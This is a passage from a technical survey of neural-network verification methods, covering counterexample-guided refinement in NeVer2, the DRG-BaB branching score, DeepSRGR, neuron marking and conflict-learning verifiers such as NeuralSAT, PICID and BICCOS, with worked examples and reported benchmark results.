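5. Otherwise, score each neuron by combining its triangle's area with its relevance at this input. Relevance comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method for explaining a network's output by dividing it among the neurons that contributed to it.
6. Raise the levels of the neurons with the best scores, run the analysis once more and return the result.

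Step 6 does not lead back to step 2, so the method refines only once.

### The experiment on ACAS Xu

Demarchi and Guidotti tested the method on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, using two properties that forbid the advice "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead. Out of 84 network-property pairs, they kept the nine that NeVer2 could not decide with triangles alone. These involve seven networks, and the property holds in all nine cases.

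Demarchi and Guidotti compared mixed analysis with two guided variants. CEGAR-PS multiplies relevance by area and refines the six highest-scoring neurons in the whole network. CEGAR-mR weights the ranking from mixed analysis by relevance and refines one neuron in each of the six hidden layers. All three methods refine six neurons. Because the guided variants involve random sampling, each was run ten times on every case.

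| Property, network | Mixed: result, seconds | CEGAR-PS: proofs, seconds | CEGAR-mR: proofs, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1_1 | proved; 13 | 3 of 10; 10 | 9 of 10; 9 |
| 3, 1_3 | proved; 10 | 6 of 10; 14 | 0 of 10; 10 |
| 3, 2_3 | proved; 7 | 9 of 10; 10 | 6 of 10; 7 |
| 3, 4_3 | proved; 15 | 10 of 10; 17 | 10 of 10; 14 |
| 3, 5_1 | proved; 6 | 10 of 10; 11 | 10 of 10; 9 |
| 4, 1_1 | proved; 11 | 0 of 10; 10 | 0 of 10; 9 |
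| 4, 1_3 | proved; 8 | 0 of 10; 16 | 0 of 10; 11 |
| 4, 3_2 | proved; 12 | 10 of 10; 12 | 10 of 10; 12 |
| 4, 4_2 | proved; 12 | 10 of 10; 11 | 10 of 10; 12 |

Mixed analysis, which uses no counterexample, proved all nine cases. The two counterexample-guided variants, CEGAR-PS and CEGAR-mR, succeeded in all ten runs on only four cases, the same four for both. Over 90 runs each, CEGAR-PS found 58 proofs and CEGAR-mR found 55. Neither was meaningfully faster than mixed analysis.

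### Why the guided variants did worse

Demarchi and Guidotti think the main reason is that the guided variants rank all the neurons in advance, using areas from the first analysis. Refining one neuron changes the errors of later ones, but the ranking isn't updated to reflect this. For example, if a later layer contains a copy of a neuron that NeVer2 has already split, the copy is stable in both parts and has no triangle left. Mixed analysis would then pick a different neuron in that layer, but a guided variant could still use one of its six refinements on the copy.

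This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it. Unlike the guided variants, mixed analysis updates its ranking as it goes and ignores the counterexample. A fixed ranking by area alone would have shown how much the updating matters. Without that comparison, the result can't show what effect, if any, the counterexample had.

The random search for an input is another likely weakness, because a neuron's score can depend on where the search stops. In the two-neuron network for max(x, y), no input in the unit square produces the relaxation's output of 1.5, but the search can leave the square, and the inputs (1, 1.5) and (1.5, 1) both produce exactly 1.5. The neuron for y − x causes the whole error in the relaxation. At (1, 1.5) it contributes 0.5 to the output, so it has some relevance. At (1.5, 1) it is inactive and contributes nothing, so under the usual propagation rules its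 relevance and product score are both zero.

Relevance also describes how the real network behaves at an input, while the verifier must find where the relaxation departs from that behavior. At the actual spurious point, x = y = 1, the neuron for y − x has a large gap, but its relevance is again zero.

NeVer2 could have found these gaps without a search. The star set's original variables still describe the input, and each triangle has its own variable for the neuron's output, so an unsafe point in the final set gives an input and a relaxed value for every neuron. Demarchi and Guidotti reject this way of recovering inputs because, after relaxation, the set no longer describes exactly the inputs that violate the property. This inexactness matters for reporting violations, but a spurious input is enough for choosing a refinement.

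The test is also severe because it allowed only one round of refinement, so the method had to identify six neurons at once from one sampled point. More rounds would eventually have produced a proof, since Guidotti and colleagues had proved all nine cases by treating every neuron exactly, taking 33 to 460 seconds per case.

Nine cases from one family of networks are also a small sample. Repeating each case ten times measures the effect of the random sampling but adds no new problems, and because every property holds, the test does not measure how well the search finds real violations. The baseline was also unstable. In 2021, mixed analysis failed on property 4 for networks 1_1 and 1_3, the two cases that neither guided variant ever proved. It succeeded on both a year later, and Demarchi and Guidotti do not explain why. With the 2021 results as the baseline, the gap would have been seven cases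 to four.

The experiment is therefore good evidence against these two scores but weak evidence against counterexample guidance in general. Li and colleagues later reported better results by using the counterexample differently.

### Tracing a counterexample to its cause

Link's bachelor's thesis, *Verification of FNN with Piecewise Linear Activation Functions Using CEGAR* (2025), describes a more recent method that avoids both the random search and the limit of one round. This method also starts from star sets with relaxed activation functions. If the final set contains an unsafe point, the method works backward through the computation and uses the solver Z3 to find the relaxed neuron that introduced that point. It then computes that neuron exactly, redoes only the steps that follow, and repeats until it has either a proof or a real violation.

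Link's search is closer to BLAST than ordinary branch and bound is, because each edge in its tree is a step of the network's computation and refinement can begin partway along a path.

Link tested the method on eight networks that keep a drone hovering at a chosen height, with a limit of one hour per problem. For the smaller of two input regions, it was faster than exact analysis on three networks. It took 87 seconds instead of 159 on one, and 26 minutes on another where exact analysis ran out of time. It was slower on the other five. On one of them it took 314 seconds instead of 140, although it made only about half as many checks, because every triangle adds variables and constraints that make a check harder. Link compared the method only with exact and fully relaxed analysis, so the results don't show how it compares with a rule that picks neurons without a counterexample.

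Once a neuron had caused a spurious counterexample anywhere, the fastest version treated that neuron exactly for the rest of the search. This produced more sets to check but avoided tracing later counterexamples to the same neuron, and it reduced the time on the three slowest networks by 41% to 48%. Adding a predicate only where a proof has failed, as BLAST does, can therefore be slower when the same predicate is needed in many places.

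NeVer2 has since moved to branch and bound. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) describes a version that builds a search tree by splitting on unstable ReLUs. This version looks for a real counterexample when a bound fails, but it chooses the next neuron to split by how early its layer is or by the area of its relaxation. The developers still call this procedure an "abstraction-refinement search" in the tool's documentation, NeVerTools' *Command-line interface*.

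## Choosing splits from a spurious counterexample: DRG-BaB

NeVer2's guided variants used one sampled point to choose six neurons and then stopped. In March 2026, Li and colleagues published DRG-BaB, a method that finds a new counterexample for every split. They named it after its score, the directional relaxation gap, and built it into α,β-CROWN, a verifier that combines adjustable slopes with β-CROWN's multipliers.

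When a subproblem's bound fails to prove the property, the verifier finds an input, called the witness, where the bound is lowest. If the witness is a real violation, the search ends. Otherwise, the verifier uses it to choose the next neuron to split.

### Finding the witness

Fast incomplete analyses usually return no counterexample when they fail, as Meng and colleagues noted in 2022. Li and colleagues considered three ways to get one. A linear program would give the exact point where the relaxation is worst, but linear-program solvers usually run on a CPU, while α,β-CROWN bounds thousands of subproblems at once on a GPU. An adversarial attack, which follows gradients to search for a real violation, is faster, but a failed attack returns an input that satisfies the property, so the verifier has no violation to analyze.

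DRG-BaB gets the witness in a third way, from a by-product of the bound. Bound propagation already produces a linear function w·x + b that lies below the margin everywhere in the region. The witness is a corner of the input box where this function is lowest. It takes the lower end of an input's range if that input's coefficient in w is zero or positive, and the upper end if the coefficient is negative.

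In the two-neuron network for max(x, y), the margin for the property "the output is at most 1" is 1 − x − a. The upper line of the triangle gives a ≤ (y − x + 1)/2, so the margin is at least (1 − x − y)/2. The coefficients of x and y are both negative, so the witness is x = y = 1, the same input that the linear program returned.

### The score

Let A be the coefficient of a neuron's output in the linear lower bound on the margin. It is roughly the negative of g in BaBSR's score. If A is negative, the score is

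|A| · (u(z − l)/(u − l) − max(0, z))

and otherwise it is zero. The expression in parentheses is the gap between the upper line and the ReLU. In the paper's notation, z is the pre-activation that the real network has at the witness.

BaBSR's slack term has the same form, but it measures the gap at z = 0, where the gap is largest. DRG-BaB measures the gap at the witness and omits BaBSR's correction for the constant term.

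This change fixes the earlier example in which BaBSR chose the wrong neuron:

output = ReLU(x) + ReLU(y − x) + 2·ReLU(v)

The property is that the output is at most 3, and the witness is x = y = v = 1. At the witness, the neuron for v has a pre-activation of 1, the upper end of its range, where the upper line meets the ReLU, so its score is 0. The neuron for y − x has a gap of 0.5 and a score of 0.5. DRG-BaB splits on y − x and needs two leaves, whereas BaBSR and FSB split on v first and need three.

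Li and colleagues give an example with two neurons that have equal weight in the output. The first has bounds of −2 and 18, and its pre-activation at the witness is 8. Its upper line, 0.9z + 1.8, reaches 9 there, a gap of 1 from the ReLU's output. The second has bounds of −4 and 4 and a pre-activation of 0, where its upper line, 0.5z + 2, gives a gap of 2. DRG-BaB splits the second neuron because its gap is larger, although its range is less than half as wide.

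A rule that ranks neurons by width would split the first neuron, and so would NeVer2's mixed analysis, which ranks them by the area of the triangle. But if neither neuron has a constant term, BaBSR also chooses the second, because its gap at z = 0 is 2 and the first neuron's is 1.8.

The backward pass replaces each neuron's output with a line, and each replacement lowers the bound at the witness by |A| times the gap. Before any phase split, these amounts add up to the whole difference between the real margin and the linear bound, if we also count errors from the lower lines. This holds for neurons in deeper layers because we use their real pre-activations.

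The network that computes the largest of three inputs shows this. With x and w in [0, 1] and y in [0, 2], the witness is x = 1, y = 2 and w = 1. The real output there is 2, while the linear bound allows 2.63. The neuron for y − x accounts for 0.23 of the 0.63 difference, and the neuron for w − m accounts for 0.40.

### Leaving some errors to the slopes

The score is zero for neurons with a positive A because the backward pass uses their lower line αz, whose slope the verifier can adjust without splitting. For a negative A, it uses the upper line, which depends only on l and u. Li and colleagues therefore reserve splits for errors from the upper line.

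An exact linear program gives another reason. If A is positive, a smaller output lowers the margin, so the program's solution has the output at the bottom of the triangle. That boundary is the ReLU itself, so the neuron has no gap there.

Li and colleagues tested this choice on three CIFAR-10 networks, again called Base, Wide and Deep, by comparing the score with a version that counts both kinds of error. On problems that both versions solved, ignoring the lower-line errors reduced the average number of branches from 43,855 to 578 on Base, from 1,334 to 227 on Wide and from 976 to 9 on Deep. The version that ignores these errors needed more branches on only one problem, on Base. On Deep, 86 of the 100 problems took the same number of branches with both versions, so the whole difference comes from the other 14.

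### Comparison with BaBSR and FSB

The main experiment compares three branching rules inside α,β-CROWN. It adds a convolutional MNIST network called ConvBig to the three CIFAR-10 networks. The table gives means, with medians in parentheses.

| Network | Rule | Branches | Seconds | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep | BaBSR | 1,699 (1) | 9.80 (8.12) | 0% |
| Deep | DRG | 8 (0) | 7.07 (7.04) | 0% |
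| Deep | FSB | 6 (0) | 10.27 (10.29) | 0% |
| Wide | BaBSR | 33,533 (5) | 25.18 (4.39) | 3% |
| Wide | DRG | 52,884 (4) | 30.90 (3.04) | 4% |
| Wide | FSB | 19,768 (3) | 19.61 (3.43) | 2% |
| Base | BaBSR | 63,474 (52) | 40.66 (3.93) | 5% |
| Base | DRG | 48,757 (50) | 29.37 (3.61) | 4% |
| Base | FSB | 34,936 (32) | 26.11 (4.37) | 3% |
| ConvBig | BaBSR | 911 (0) | 8.53 (0.62) | 1% |
| ConvBig | DRG | 996 (0) | 9.64 (0.62) | 1% |
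| ConvBig | FSB | 651 (0) | 8.40 (0.72) | 1% |

DRG averaged fewer branches than BaBSR on Deep and Base, but more on Wide and ConvBig. FSB, which doesn't use a counterexample, had the lowest mean number of branches on all four networks and the lowest mean time on all except Deep.

The medians are more favorable to DRG. Its median time was lower than FSB's on all four networks and lower than BaBSR's on all three CIFAR-10 networks. On Wide, it was at least as fast as BaBSR on 93% of problems even though its mean time was higher.

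The means and medians differ because a few very long searches dominate the means. On Base, DRG averaged 578 branches over the problems that it and the two-sided version both solved, but 48,757 over all problems. One search with a million branches adds 10,000 to the mean over 100 problems. On Wide, DRG timed out on one more problem than BaBSR, which could explain much of the difference between their means.

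The most striking result, 8 branches instead of 1,699 on Deep, also comes from a few problems, since BaBSR's median there was one branch. The mean time fell by only 28%. Half the problems on Deep needed no branches with either DRG or FSB, but the median time was 7.04 seconds with DRG and 10.29 with FSB. Better splits can't save time on problems that need no splits, so some of DRG's speed advantage must have another cause.

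### How much the witness contributes

Li and colleagues also replaced parts of the score one at a time. One version uses the real network's gradient at the witness instead of the relaxation's coefficient A. Two others keep A but measure the gap elsewhere, one at the center of the input box and the other at the upper line's intercept, z = 0. The table gives the mean number of branches and mean time in seconds.

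| Sensitivity | Where the gap is measured | Deep | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real gradient | Witness | 310,939; 212.1 | 695,209; 398.0 |
| Relaxation's coefficient | Intercept | 11,385; 14.9 | 96,097; 55.2 |
| Relaxation's coefficient | Center | 11; 7.5 | 79,847; 45.1 |
| Relaxation's coefficient | Witness | 8; 7.1 | 52,884; 30.9 |

On Deep, replacing the coefficient with a real gradient increased the number of branches from 8 to 310,939, while using the center instead of the witness increased it only to 11. Most of the gain over the gradient version therefore comes from the relaxation's coefficients rather than the location of the failed bound.

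Real gradients do badly because they are zero for any neuron that is inactive at the witness, even one whose relaxed output causes the failure.

On Deep, the advantage over BaBSR seems to depend on measuring every neuron's gap at one actual input. The coefficients alone don't explain it, since BaBSR already uses similar ones, and the version that measures the gap at the intercept has the same coefficients but needed 11,385 branches. The center works almost as well as the witness. For a robustness problem, the center is usually the original image, and it stays the same after every phase split, so it contains no information about where a proof failed.

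The witness helped more on Wide, where using it instead of the center reduced the mean number of branches by about a third. But long searches also dominate the means on Wide, and both versions had a median of four branches.

### Earlier splits and the progress property

If a neuron has a gap at the linear program's abstract counterexample, splitting that neuron removes the counterexample from both children. This removal is not guaranteed for DRG-BaB's witness.

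One reason is that the witness may lie outside the subproblem. The witness minimizes a linear function over the whole input box, while the subproblem also has phase conditions from earlier splits. β-CROWN's multipliers change the linear function to account for these conditions, but its minimum over the box can still be at an input that violates them.

For example, let x range over [0, 1] and y over [0, 2], and consider the child where y − x ≥ 0. Suppose that the margin there is y − 2x plus a constant. With a multiplier β, the linear function becomes

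y − 2x − β(y − x) = (1 − β)y − (2 − β)x

The best multiplier is β = 1, which reduces the objective to −x. The coefficient of y is zero, so the formula sets y to its lower bound. The witness is x = 1 and y = 0, which violates y ≥ x and belongs to the other child. A linear program would instead return x = y = 1.

The bound is correct in this example, since both points give −1. But the verifier would measure the gaps of the remaining neurons at an input that the subproblem excludes. This can't happen at the root, and it becomes more likely as the number of splits grows. It might contribute to DRG's long searches on Wide, though the experiments do not test this.

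The other reason is that a deeper neuron's real pre-activation can differ from its pre-activation in the relaxation. In the network that computes the largest of three inputs, take x = 1, y = 2 and w = 0. The last neuron's real pre-activation is −2, where the gap is 0.1, but the relaxation can give it −7/3, its lower bound, where the gap is 0. A neuron can therefore have a positive score but no gap at the abstract counterexample, and splitting it would leave that counterexample in one of the children.

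Li and colleagues say that each split excludes the spurious behavior from both children, which is often true near the root. In general, the witness gives an estimate of where the relaxation is too loose.

### DeepSRGR: using the whole spurious region

A failed proof gives a counterexample, which is a single point, and also defines a region of abstract violations. *Improving Neural Network Verification through Spurious Region Guided Refinement* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses this region to tighten the bounds without splitting. Its tool, DeepSRGR, builds on DeepPoly, a bound propagation method very similar to CROWN.

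If DeepPoly fails to prove a property, DeepSRGR adds the negation of the property to DeepPoly's linear constraints. Any real violation must satisfy the combined constraints, so if they have no solution, the property holds. Otherwise, DeepSRGR uses linear programs to find the smallest and largest values each input and each unstable neuron can take under these constraints, then runs DeepPoly again with the narrower ranges and repeats the process.

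Their example has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, between −1 and 1, and two outputs:

y₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and y₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 2.5)

The property is that y₂ is larger than y₁. The second neuron is always active. For the first, the triangle gives y₁ ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1, so y₂ − y₁ is at least

x₁/2 + 3x₂/2 + 1.5

This can be as low as −0.5, so the proof fails. A real violation would make this expression zero or negative, which requires x₁ + 3x₂ ≤ −3. Since neither input is below −1, x₁ can be at most 0 and x₂ at most −2/3. The range of x₁ − x₂ shrinks from [−2, 2] to [−1/3, 1], which makes the first neuron's triangle much smaller. The lower bound on y₂ − y₁ rises to 0.25, which proves the property.

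If the new range for an unstable neuron contains only one sign, DeepSRGR can fix its phase. This has the same effect as a phase split in which one child is already closed.

Yang and colleagues say their method is similar in spirit to CEGAR but uses the whole region because a concrete counterexample is hard to construct in their setting. Using the region takes more computation, since each round needs two linear programs for every input and every unstable neuron. A 784-pixel MNIST image requires 1,568 for the inputs alone.

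The method is also incomplete. For the two-neuron network and the property that the output is at most 1, the extra constraint is x + y ≥ 1. Each input can still take any value from 0 to 1, and y − x any value from −1 to 1, so the constraint doesn't tighten these bounds and only a split can finish the proof.

### Marking the neurons responsible

*Using Counterexamples to Improve Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Afzal, Gupta and Akshay, 2023) follows CEGAR more closely. Its method gives the constraints from DeepPoly and the negated property to a solver, which returns an input and a relaxed value for every neuron. If this counterexample is spurious, the method marks certain neurons, replaces their relaxations with exact encodings and calls the solver again.

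Afzal (2026), in *From Counterexamples to Confidence*, his doctoral thesis, explains how the method chooses neurons to mark. His example has two inputs, x and y, between −1 and 1, and two layers of ReLU neurons:

- p = ReLU(x − y) and q = ReLU(x + y)
- r = ReLU(p − q) and s = ReLU(q − p/2)

The outputs are r − s and r + s, and the property is that the first is at most the second. The property holds because s is never negative. But DeepPoly's linear lower bound for s allows negative values, so the proof fails.

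The solver returns x = 0.5 and y = −0.3, with relaxed values that lead to outputs of 0.7 and 0.5. The real network gives 0.6 for both, so the counterexample is spurious. All four neurons have a gap at this point, so splitting any of them would remove the counterexample, but only s matters for the property.

To find s, the method fixes the inputs and the violating outputs and lets the values in between vary. It then goes through the layers in order and tries to give each neuron its real value. In the first layer, p and q can take their real values, 0.8 and 0.2, without ruling out the violating outputs. In the second layer, r can take its real value of 0.6, but s can't take its real value of 0, because outputs of 0.7 and 0.5 require s = −0.1. The method marks s, and the next call to the solver proves the property.

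Each of these steps is a MaxSAT problem, in which a solver must satisfy some constraints and as many of the others as it can. A second version starts from the last layer and, in this example, needs one MaxSAT call instead of two, with about half as many constraints.

DRG-BaB also leaves errors like the one in s to slope optimization. The margin is 2s, so s has a positive coefficient, and α-CROWN can prove the property by setting the slope of the lower line to 0. The example shows how marking works, but a verifier with adjustable slopes wouldn't need marking here.

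A marked neuron stays exact for the rest of the search and over the whole input region. Marking therefore refines the abstraction globally, as basic CEGAR does. The solver splits the marked neurons internally.

Afzal and colleagues report that their method outperformed other refinements of DeepPoly and verified several problems on which all leading tools failed. In their tests, α,β-CROWN did worse than Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, although it had done better in the 2022 verification competition. They suggest that the benchmarks and α,β-CROWN's use of a graphics processor in the competition may explain the difference. They did not compare their method with MN-BaB, which needs a graphics processor.

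*Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (Liao, Genest and colleagues, 2025) reports that the method has so far scaled only to fairly small networks, of about 500 neurons, because it has to mark many of them and finish each round before starting the next.

### Why guidance helped here and not in NeVer2

Liao and colleagues also use a relaxed solution to choose neurons. Their method computes bounds with many small integer programs, each of which encodes only a few ReLUs exactly. To choose these ReLUs, it solves one linear program and scores each neuron by its gap at the solution and that gap's effect on the bound. For one image on a CIFAR-10 network with 16,634 ReLUs, 10 neurons chosen this way gave the same accuracy as 22 chosen by a score adapted from FSB. For a second image, the adapted score needed about three times as many neurons.

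The same score did badly as a fixed splitting order. When 50 neurons were encoded exactly, the solver took 759 seconds with this order and 253 seconds with the order from the FSB score. Liao and colleagues explain that their score is accurate for only one branch of the search. After a few splits, the relaxation fails somewhere else, and the old solution no longer shows which neurons are responsible.

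This supports Demarchi and Guidotti's explanation that NeVer2's results came from the guided variants ranking all the neurons in advance. DRG-BaB calculates a new witness and new scores in every subproblem.

NeVer2 also scored neurons by their relevance in the real network, a measure similar to the gradients that did so badly in DRG-BaB's ablation. It used triangle area as well, which doesn't depend on where the proof fails. Its random search could leave the input box, while DRG-BaB's witness is always inside it. The two methods ran on different networks against different baselines, so we can't tell from the experiments how much each difference matters.

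A counterexample can therefore improve the choice of splits if the verifier updates it after each split and uses it to measure errors in the relaxation. The improvement is modest so far. DRG takes about as long as BaBSR to choose each split and usually beats it on typical problems, but not reliably on the hardest ones. FSB's trial bounds give smaller trees on average without using a counterexample.

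The two approaches could also be combined. In the example with v, DRG's score would put y − x on FSB's shortlist, and the trial bounds would then confirm that it is the better choice. Li and colleagues treat FSB only as a reference and do not test this combination.

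## Reusing what a closed branch proved: learned conflicts

When plain branch and bound closes a subproblem, it discards what it proved there. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* that no information passes from the closed branch to the open ones. BLAST does reuse results, because a region it has already verified can cover a new one elsewhere in the search. SAT solvers also reuse results by recording each failure as a new clause, and several network verifiers have adopted this technique.

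These verifiers record conflicts. A conflict is a set of phase choices that no violating input can satisfy, either because the property always holds under those choices or because no input in the region meets them all. Each conflict gives a conflict clause, which requires at least one of the choices to be different.

### A conflict among three neurons

Take three copies of the two-neuron network for max(x, y), each with its own inputs, and add up their outputs. Each copy has one unstable neuron, and we can call these neurons A, B and C. In every copy x ranges over [0, 1]. In A's copy y does too, but in the other two y ranges only over [0, 0.75]. The property to prove is that the total is at most 3. Since the copies share no inputs, the bound on the total is the sum of three separate bounds:

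| Neuron | Bound if relaxed | Bound if active | Bound if inactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1.32 | 0.75 | 1 |
| C | 1.32 | 0.75 | 1 |

Suppose the verifier splits on A, then B, then C. With A and B active, the bound is 1 + 0.75 + 1.32 = 3.07, so the verifier has to split on C as well. With all three active, the bound is 2.5, which is 0.5 below the limit of 3, and the branch closes. If A were still relaxed, the bound would be 1.5 + 0.75 + 0.75 = 3, and the branch would still close. The choice for A was therefore unnecessary, and the conflict is "B active, C active".

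The clause helps in the other half of the tree, where A is inactive. Once the verifier makes B active there, the clause forces C to be inactive, by the same unit rule that SAT solvers use. The bound falls from 3.07 to 2.75, and the branch closes without a split on C. The tree now takes six splits instead of seven. The saving would be larger if, before B and C, the verifier had split on more neurons that the proof didn't need. With ten such neurons, the clause would apply in all 1,024 subtrees.

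Other branches give less useful conflicts. With A and B active and C inactive, the bound is 2.75, but relaxing any one of the three neurons pushes it above 3. The conflict therefore includes all three choices, and its clause can't close any other branch in this tree, because every other branch differs in at least one choice. Zhou and colleagues make the same observation about conflicts in general. A conflict is useful within a single tree only if it leaves out some of the choices on its branch.

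### Covering and interpolation

Ordinary branch and bound has nothing to cover, but leaving out A's choice makes covering possible. The closed branch contains only inputs for which all three neurons are active, but the proof holds wherever B and C are active, and that larger region extends into the other half of the tree. Any later subproblem inside it is already verified, much as a covered node is in BLAST. Covering is a part of lazy abstraction that basic branch and bound lacks, so learning brings the two methods closer.

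A network verifier that learns from conflicts still learns a narrower kind of fact than a program verifier can. In 2006 Kenneth McMillan published a version of lazy abstraction that takes its predicates from interpolants. An interpolant comes from splitting an impossible error path into two parts. It is a condition that follows from the first part, contradicts the second, and contains only variables that occur in both.

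In the absolute-value program, for example, the path that enters the "then" branch and violates the assertion can be split into two parts. The first part makes b true exactly when x ≥ 0 and then requires b to be true. The second part sets y to x and requires y < 0. The two parts share only x, and x ≥ 0 is an interpolant. This predicate also appears in the program text, but it doesn't have to, because the method derives it from the proof that the path is impossible.

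We can do the same with the conflict between B and C. The first part is B's copy with B active, and the second is the rest of the network with C active and a total above 3. They share only m, the output of B's copy. The first part implies m ≤ 0.75, which contradicts the second because the rest of the network contributes at most 2.25. The predicate m ≤ 0.75 is new, and it also holds for inputs where B is inactive and x is at most 0.75. No clause about phases can describe that region, since a clause only recombines predicates from the fixed list.

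### NeuralSAT: clauses and restarts

*A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2023) presents NeuralSAT, a verifier built around the search algorithm of modern SAT solvers. NeuralSAT tests each set of phase choices with linear programs and bound propagation. If the test rules out a violation, NeuralSAT learns a clause.

NeuralSAT can also combine clauses to find which earlier decisions caused a failure. In one of the paper's examples, the third decision makes neuron 5 inactive and the sixth makes neuron 1 active. Existing clauses then force neurons 2, 3 and 4 to be active, but another clause forbids neurons 3 and 4 from both being active. Tracing this contradiction back gives the new clause "neuron 1 is inactive or neuron 5 is active". NeuralSAT then returns directly to the third decision, skipping the fourth and fifth because they didn't contribute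 to the contradiction, and makes neuron 1 inactive.

NeuralSAT also restarts from time to time: it drops all its decisions, keeps its learned clauses and splits in a different order. A clause that contains every choice on its branch is useless in its original tree, but it can close branches in the new one.

Duong and colleagues tested this with 60 hard problems on CIFAR networks, allowing up to three restarts, each after 300 branches or 50 seconds. NeuralSAT proved 58 with restarts and 38 without. Both versions learned clauses, so the experiment measures the value of restarts, not of learning. They argue that restarts without learned clauses would do little more than change the random seed, which is plausible, but they didn't run that version.

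α,β-CROWN, which did not learn clauses at the time, proved all 60. NeuralSAT was an early prototype that its developers had not tuned, whereas α,β-CROWN had settings tuned for each benchmark, so this comparison doesn't isolate learning either. A later verifier by Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepCDCL*, learns clauses asynchronously to reduce the overhead. They report a significant speed-up in most cases on ACAS Xu and MNIST.

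### Finding the choices that a proof needs

In *PICID*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) obtain shorter clauses from the proof that closed the branch. Their verifier connects Marabou to a SAT solver. When a subproblem's linear program has no solution, Marabou can prove this by finding a weighted sum of the equations that no values within the variables' bounds can satisfy.

Their example has two neurons and three inputs, i₁, i₂ and i₃, all between 0 and 1. A violation requires the output o to be at most −2. For one branch the sum is

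i₁ − 3i₂ − i₃ + a₁ − a₂ + o = 0

Here a₁ and a₂ are each neuron's output minus its pre-activation, which is never negative. The first neuron is active in this branch, so a₁ is 0. The left side is then at most 1 − 2 = −1, so it can't equal 0. Only one bound used here, the one on a₁, comes from a phase choice, so the clause contains only that choice. If a bound comes from an earlier deduction, PICID traces that deduction back in the same way.

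Interpolation for linear arithmetic can start from the same kind of sum, but it turns part of the sum into a new predicate, whereas PICID keeps only the phase choices.

A proof can also use an unnecessary choice. In the three-neuron example, the proof of the 2.5 bound uses A's phase, so tracing the proof back could leave A in the clause, even though a weaker proof works without A.

Isac and colleagues compared PICID with a version of Marabou that writes proofs in the same format. Where the property held, PICID was 2.3 to 5 times faster on average across four benchmarks. It proved 95 properties on ACAS Xu, compared with Marabou's 82, and 209 on MNIST, compared with 165. Where the property was false, the results were mixed, and on MNIST PICID found 25 violations, compared with Marabou's 36.

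PICID also changes the branching rule, so the clauses don't account for all of the improvement. It combines Marabou's rule with VSIDS, a rule from SAT solving that favors variables involved in recent conflicts. Past conflicts therefore influence which splits it chooses, though less directly than the witness does in DRG-BaB.

### BICCOS: conflicts as cutting planes

Zhou and colleagues' BICCOS shortens conflicts by trial and error. When a branch closes, BICCOS keeps the choices with positive multipliers. These multipliers play the same role as β in β-CROWN, and a positive one means that the choice contributed to the bound. BICCOS ranks the other choices by how much the bound improved after each split and drops the lowest. It then recomputes the bound with only the remaining choices. If the property still holds, those choices form a shorter conflict, which BICCOS tries to shorten further.

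BICCOS adds each conflict to the relaxation as a linear inequality, called a cutting plane or cut. With δ marking each neuron's phase as in the exact encoding (1 for active, 0 for inactive), the cut for a conflict with k active choices is

(sum of δ over the active choices) − (sum of δ over the inactive choices) ≤ k − 1

The conflict between B and C becomes the cut δ_B + δ_C ≤ 1. Unlike a clause in a SAT solver, a cut can tighten a bound before the verifier has split on any of the neurons in the cut. This one doesn't, because the relaxed solution sets δ_B and δ_C to about 0.43 each, which already satisfies the cut. Once B is active, δ_B is 1 and the cut forces δ_C to 0.

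A cut is valid in every subproblem of the same verification problem. BICCOS therefore starts with several small trees that split on different neurons and share their cuts, then continues with one of them. It also explores shallow subproblems first, because their conflicts contain fewer choices.

Another advantage of a recorded conflict is that it stays valid as phase choices are added, whereas a newly computed bound can get worse. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* reports that, with α,β-CROWN on five networks, the bound worsened after 0.1% to 3.4% of splits.

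BICCOS is now part of α,β-CROWN. When FSB chose the splits, adding BICCOS raised the number of proofs from 119 to 125 on a CIFAR-100 benchmark and from 135 to 140 on TinyImageNet. These networks have 14.4 to 31.6 million parameters, too many for an integer-programming solver to supply useful cuts in time. The gain was larger on a smaller CIFAR network called CNN-B-Adv, where the share of images with a robustness proof rose from 47.5% to 54.5%. With cuts from an integer-programming solver, the share was only 49%.

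### Keeping conflicts for the next query

Many tasks require solving a series of similar verification problems on the same network. One example is finding the largest ε for which an image is robust, usually by a binary search that tests one value at a time. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, from March 2026, describes a version of Marabou that keeps its conflicts from one problem to the next.

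A conflict remains valid if the new problem has the same network, an input region inside the old one and a set of forbidden outputs inside the old set. Under those conditions, any violating input in the new problem would also violate the old one. A conflict from ε = 0.1 therefore holds at ε = 0.05, but it may fail at ε = 0.2. The same rule applies to input splits. Both halves of a region can use conflicts from the whole region, but neither can safely use conflicts from the other half. (Residual reasoning applies a similar idea to merged networks.)

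This verifier records every choice on a closed branch. That would be useless within one tree, but each new problem starts a new tree. The method was tested on three tasks:

- For robustness radii on an MNIST network, the average time fell from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, and the verifier finished 185 of 1,000 images instead of 160.
- For 491 problems from a spacecraft-docking controller that needed input splits, the average time fell from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds.
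- For finding small sets of pixels that guarantee a traffic-sign classification, the average set shrank only from 848.5 to 844.2 pixels. Only 70 of 1,000 images produced conflicts that the verifier could reuse.

The verifier rarely used the conflicts. In the first task, it recorded an average of 107.4 conflicts per image, but inherited conflicts closed a subproblem or fixed a phase only 8.2 times. Even so, running time fell by 26%, probably because one deduction near the top of a tree can remove a large subtree.

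### Lookahead lemmas

Each of these verifiers has to close a branch before it can learn from it. Davis and Wu (2026), in *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*, gather facts about phases before the search starts. For each unstable neuron, their method runs a quick bounding pass for each phase. If one phase is impossible, the neuron must be in the other. If a phase forces another neuron into a single phase, the method records that implication. For instance, in the earlier network with two identical copies of a neuron, making one copy active forces the other to be active.

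These lemmas involve at most two neurons. They depend on the network and the input region but not on the property, so they could apply to other properties on the same region. A SAT solver checks them at each subproblem, and the method also uses them to shorten conflicts. If B being active forces C to be active, a conflict that contains both "B is active" and "C is active" can omit the second.

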